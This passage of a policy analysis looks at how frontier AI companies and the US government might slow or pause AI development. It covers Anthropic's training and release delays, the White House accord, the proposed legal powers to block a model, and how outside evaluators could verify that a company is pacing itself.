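Häggström's principle is hard to dispute if a unilateral delay does postpone the catastrophe. Anthropic would reply that a rival might cause it instead, but that is a much stronger argument against stopping altogether than against waiting 60 days, because American frontier companies are often a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could wait 60 days once and still be ahead, but it would fall behind if it waited that long with every model.

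On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many of them did, Anthropic would lose one of its main ways of influencing the industry. Amodei describes telling recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This works only as long as people who care about safety want to join Anthropic, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with it in recent months. Departures also make a slowdown less useful, since it helps only if capable people remain to do alignment work during it.

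In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related complaint that when Anthropic competes at the frontier to raise standards there, it encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks the better practices don't justify that race if even the best existing ones are inadequate.

### Who could order a delay

The US government began with voluntary review. An executive order in June asked companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The planned rules would exempt lower-cost open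 models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The White House finalised the rules in August but had not published them by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of control and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president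 praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

The accord therefore applied something like Amodei's first step to six companies but left out his second. Nvidia could sign it even though Huang had disagreed with pacing. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

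A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would have created a narrow legal power to stop a model. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

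This power would be hard to use because it applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. Experts were unsure how to interpret the results of careful tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a government with similar evidence could seldom prove that a catastrophe was near. By the time it could, the company might already be using the model internally.

Amodei's outline six weeks later was stricter on all three points. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license. The government could use a defined administrative process to block releases, internal use and even training that posed an unacceptable risk. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

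| Route | Who can stop a model | What they must show | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review | Nobody except the developer | Nothing; participation is voluntary | Rules final in August, unpublished in September |
| White House accord | Nobody except the developer | Nothing; the promise is moral | Six companies have signed |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic has promised to revise it |
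| Amodei's November outline | The government | Unacceptable risk to the public | A proposal without a published bill |

Amodei suggested that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is necessary. Johnson describes two ways to slow development. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block the training and release of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers thresholds, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology.

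Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Under a threshold rule, an official has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about that judgement. An inspector can check compliance with a limit on computing power without making it. However, the limit slows careful and careless companies equally, and a company cannot earn permission to go faster by making its models safer. This disadvantage is fairly small while safety cases for misalignment remain so weak, because regulators could not reliably recognise the safer companies.

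### Delays and releases since September

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's restraint comes from Amodei's essay of 30 November. Besides the six-week delay to pretraining, the essay describes two other measures that press reports sometimes conflate with that delay. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

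Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models customers already use. Anthropic used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models did much of the searching. During the 14-day wait after training a new frontier model, staff may still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic hopes to formalise them later.

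Lifland has modelled how much these delays would postpone more dangerous AI. The six-week pretraining delay postpones it by a median of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept applying it, would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, covering every incremental improvement, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

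Häggström has a low opinion of the 14-day wait, but his estimate of the resulting delay is higher than Lifland's. He assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control and no progress during each wait, for a total of 84 days. Lifland's lower figures are more realistic about progress during the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

OpenAI's clearest delays were the two-week training pause and the postponement of its largest run, both announced in August, before Altman endorsed pacing. Each was a response to a security failure or a dangerous capability, so they resemble an if-then commitment more than an agreed slowdown. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

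Releases continued through the autumn. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. It ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both successors to models released only months earlier. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month, shortly before announcing its pause on new releases. Amazon, which had taken no part in the September exchange, published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December.

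These dates are weak evidence about pacing. A model released in November reflects research from months before, and a company could release many small improvements while slowing its largest training runs. It could also delay a release while its internal models kept improving at the same rate.

A delay in training is just as hard to interpret, because companies often reschedule large runs when chips arrive late or an experiment fails. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's delay only on 30 November, the last day of the month in which training was due to start. If the company had given its embedded evaluators a dated plan in advance, they could have confirmed how far the schedule moved and why. They could also check whether the computing power set aside for the run went to safety work or to other capability research.

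Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people from its model-building teams is better evidence of pacing, because a company that was merely waiting for chips would have no reason to do it. Its promise to extend the delay if safety work is unfinished is also evidence of pacing, though Anthropic has not published the standard it will apply. A company's response to a rival's stronger model would be another sign. A company on a normal commercial schedule would probably speed up, while one that was pacing itself would wait until its safeguards were ready.

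An agreement to slow down would need this kind of evidence from every member. If Google's evaluators could see only whether Google was keeping to its plan, and Anthropic's evaluators could see only whether Anthropic was keeping to its plan, neither company would know whether the condition for its own restraint still held.
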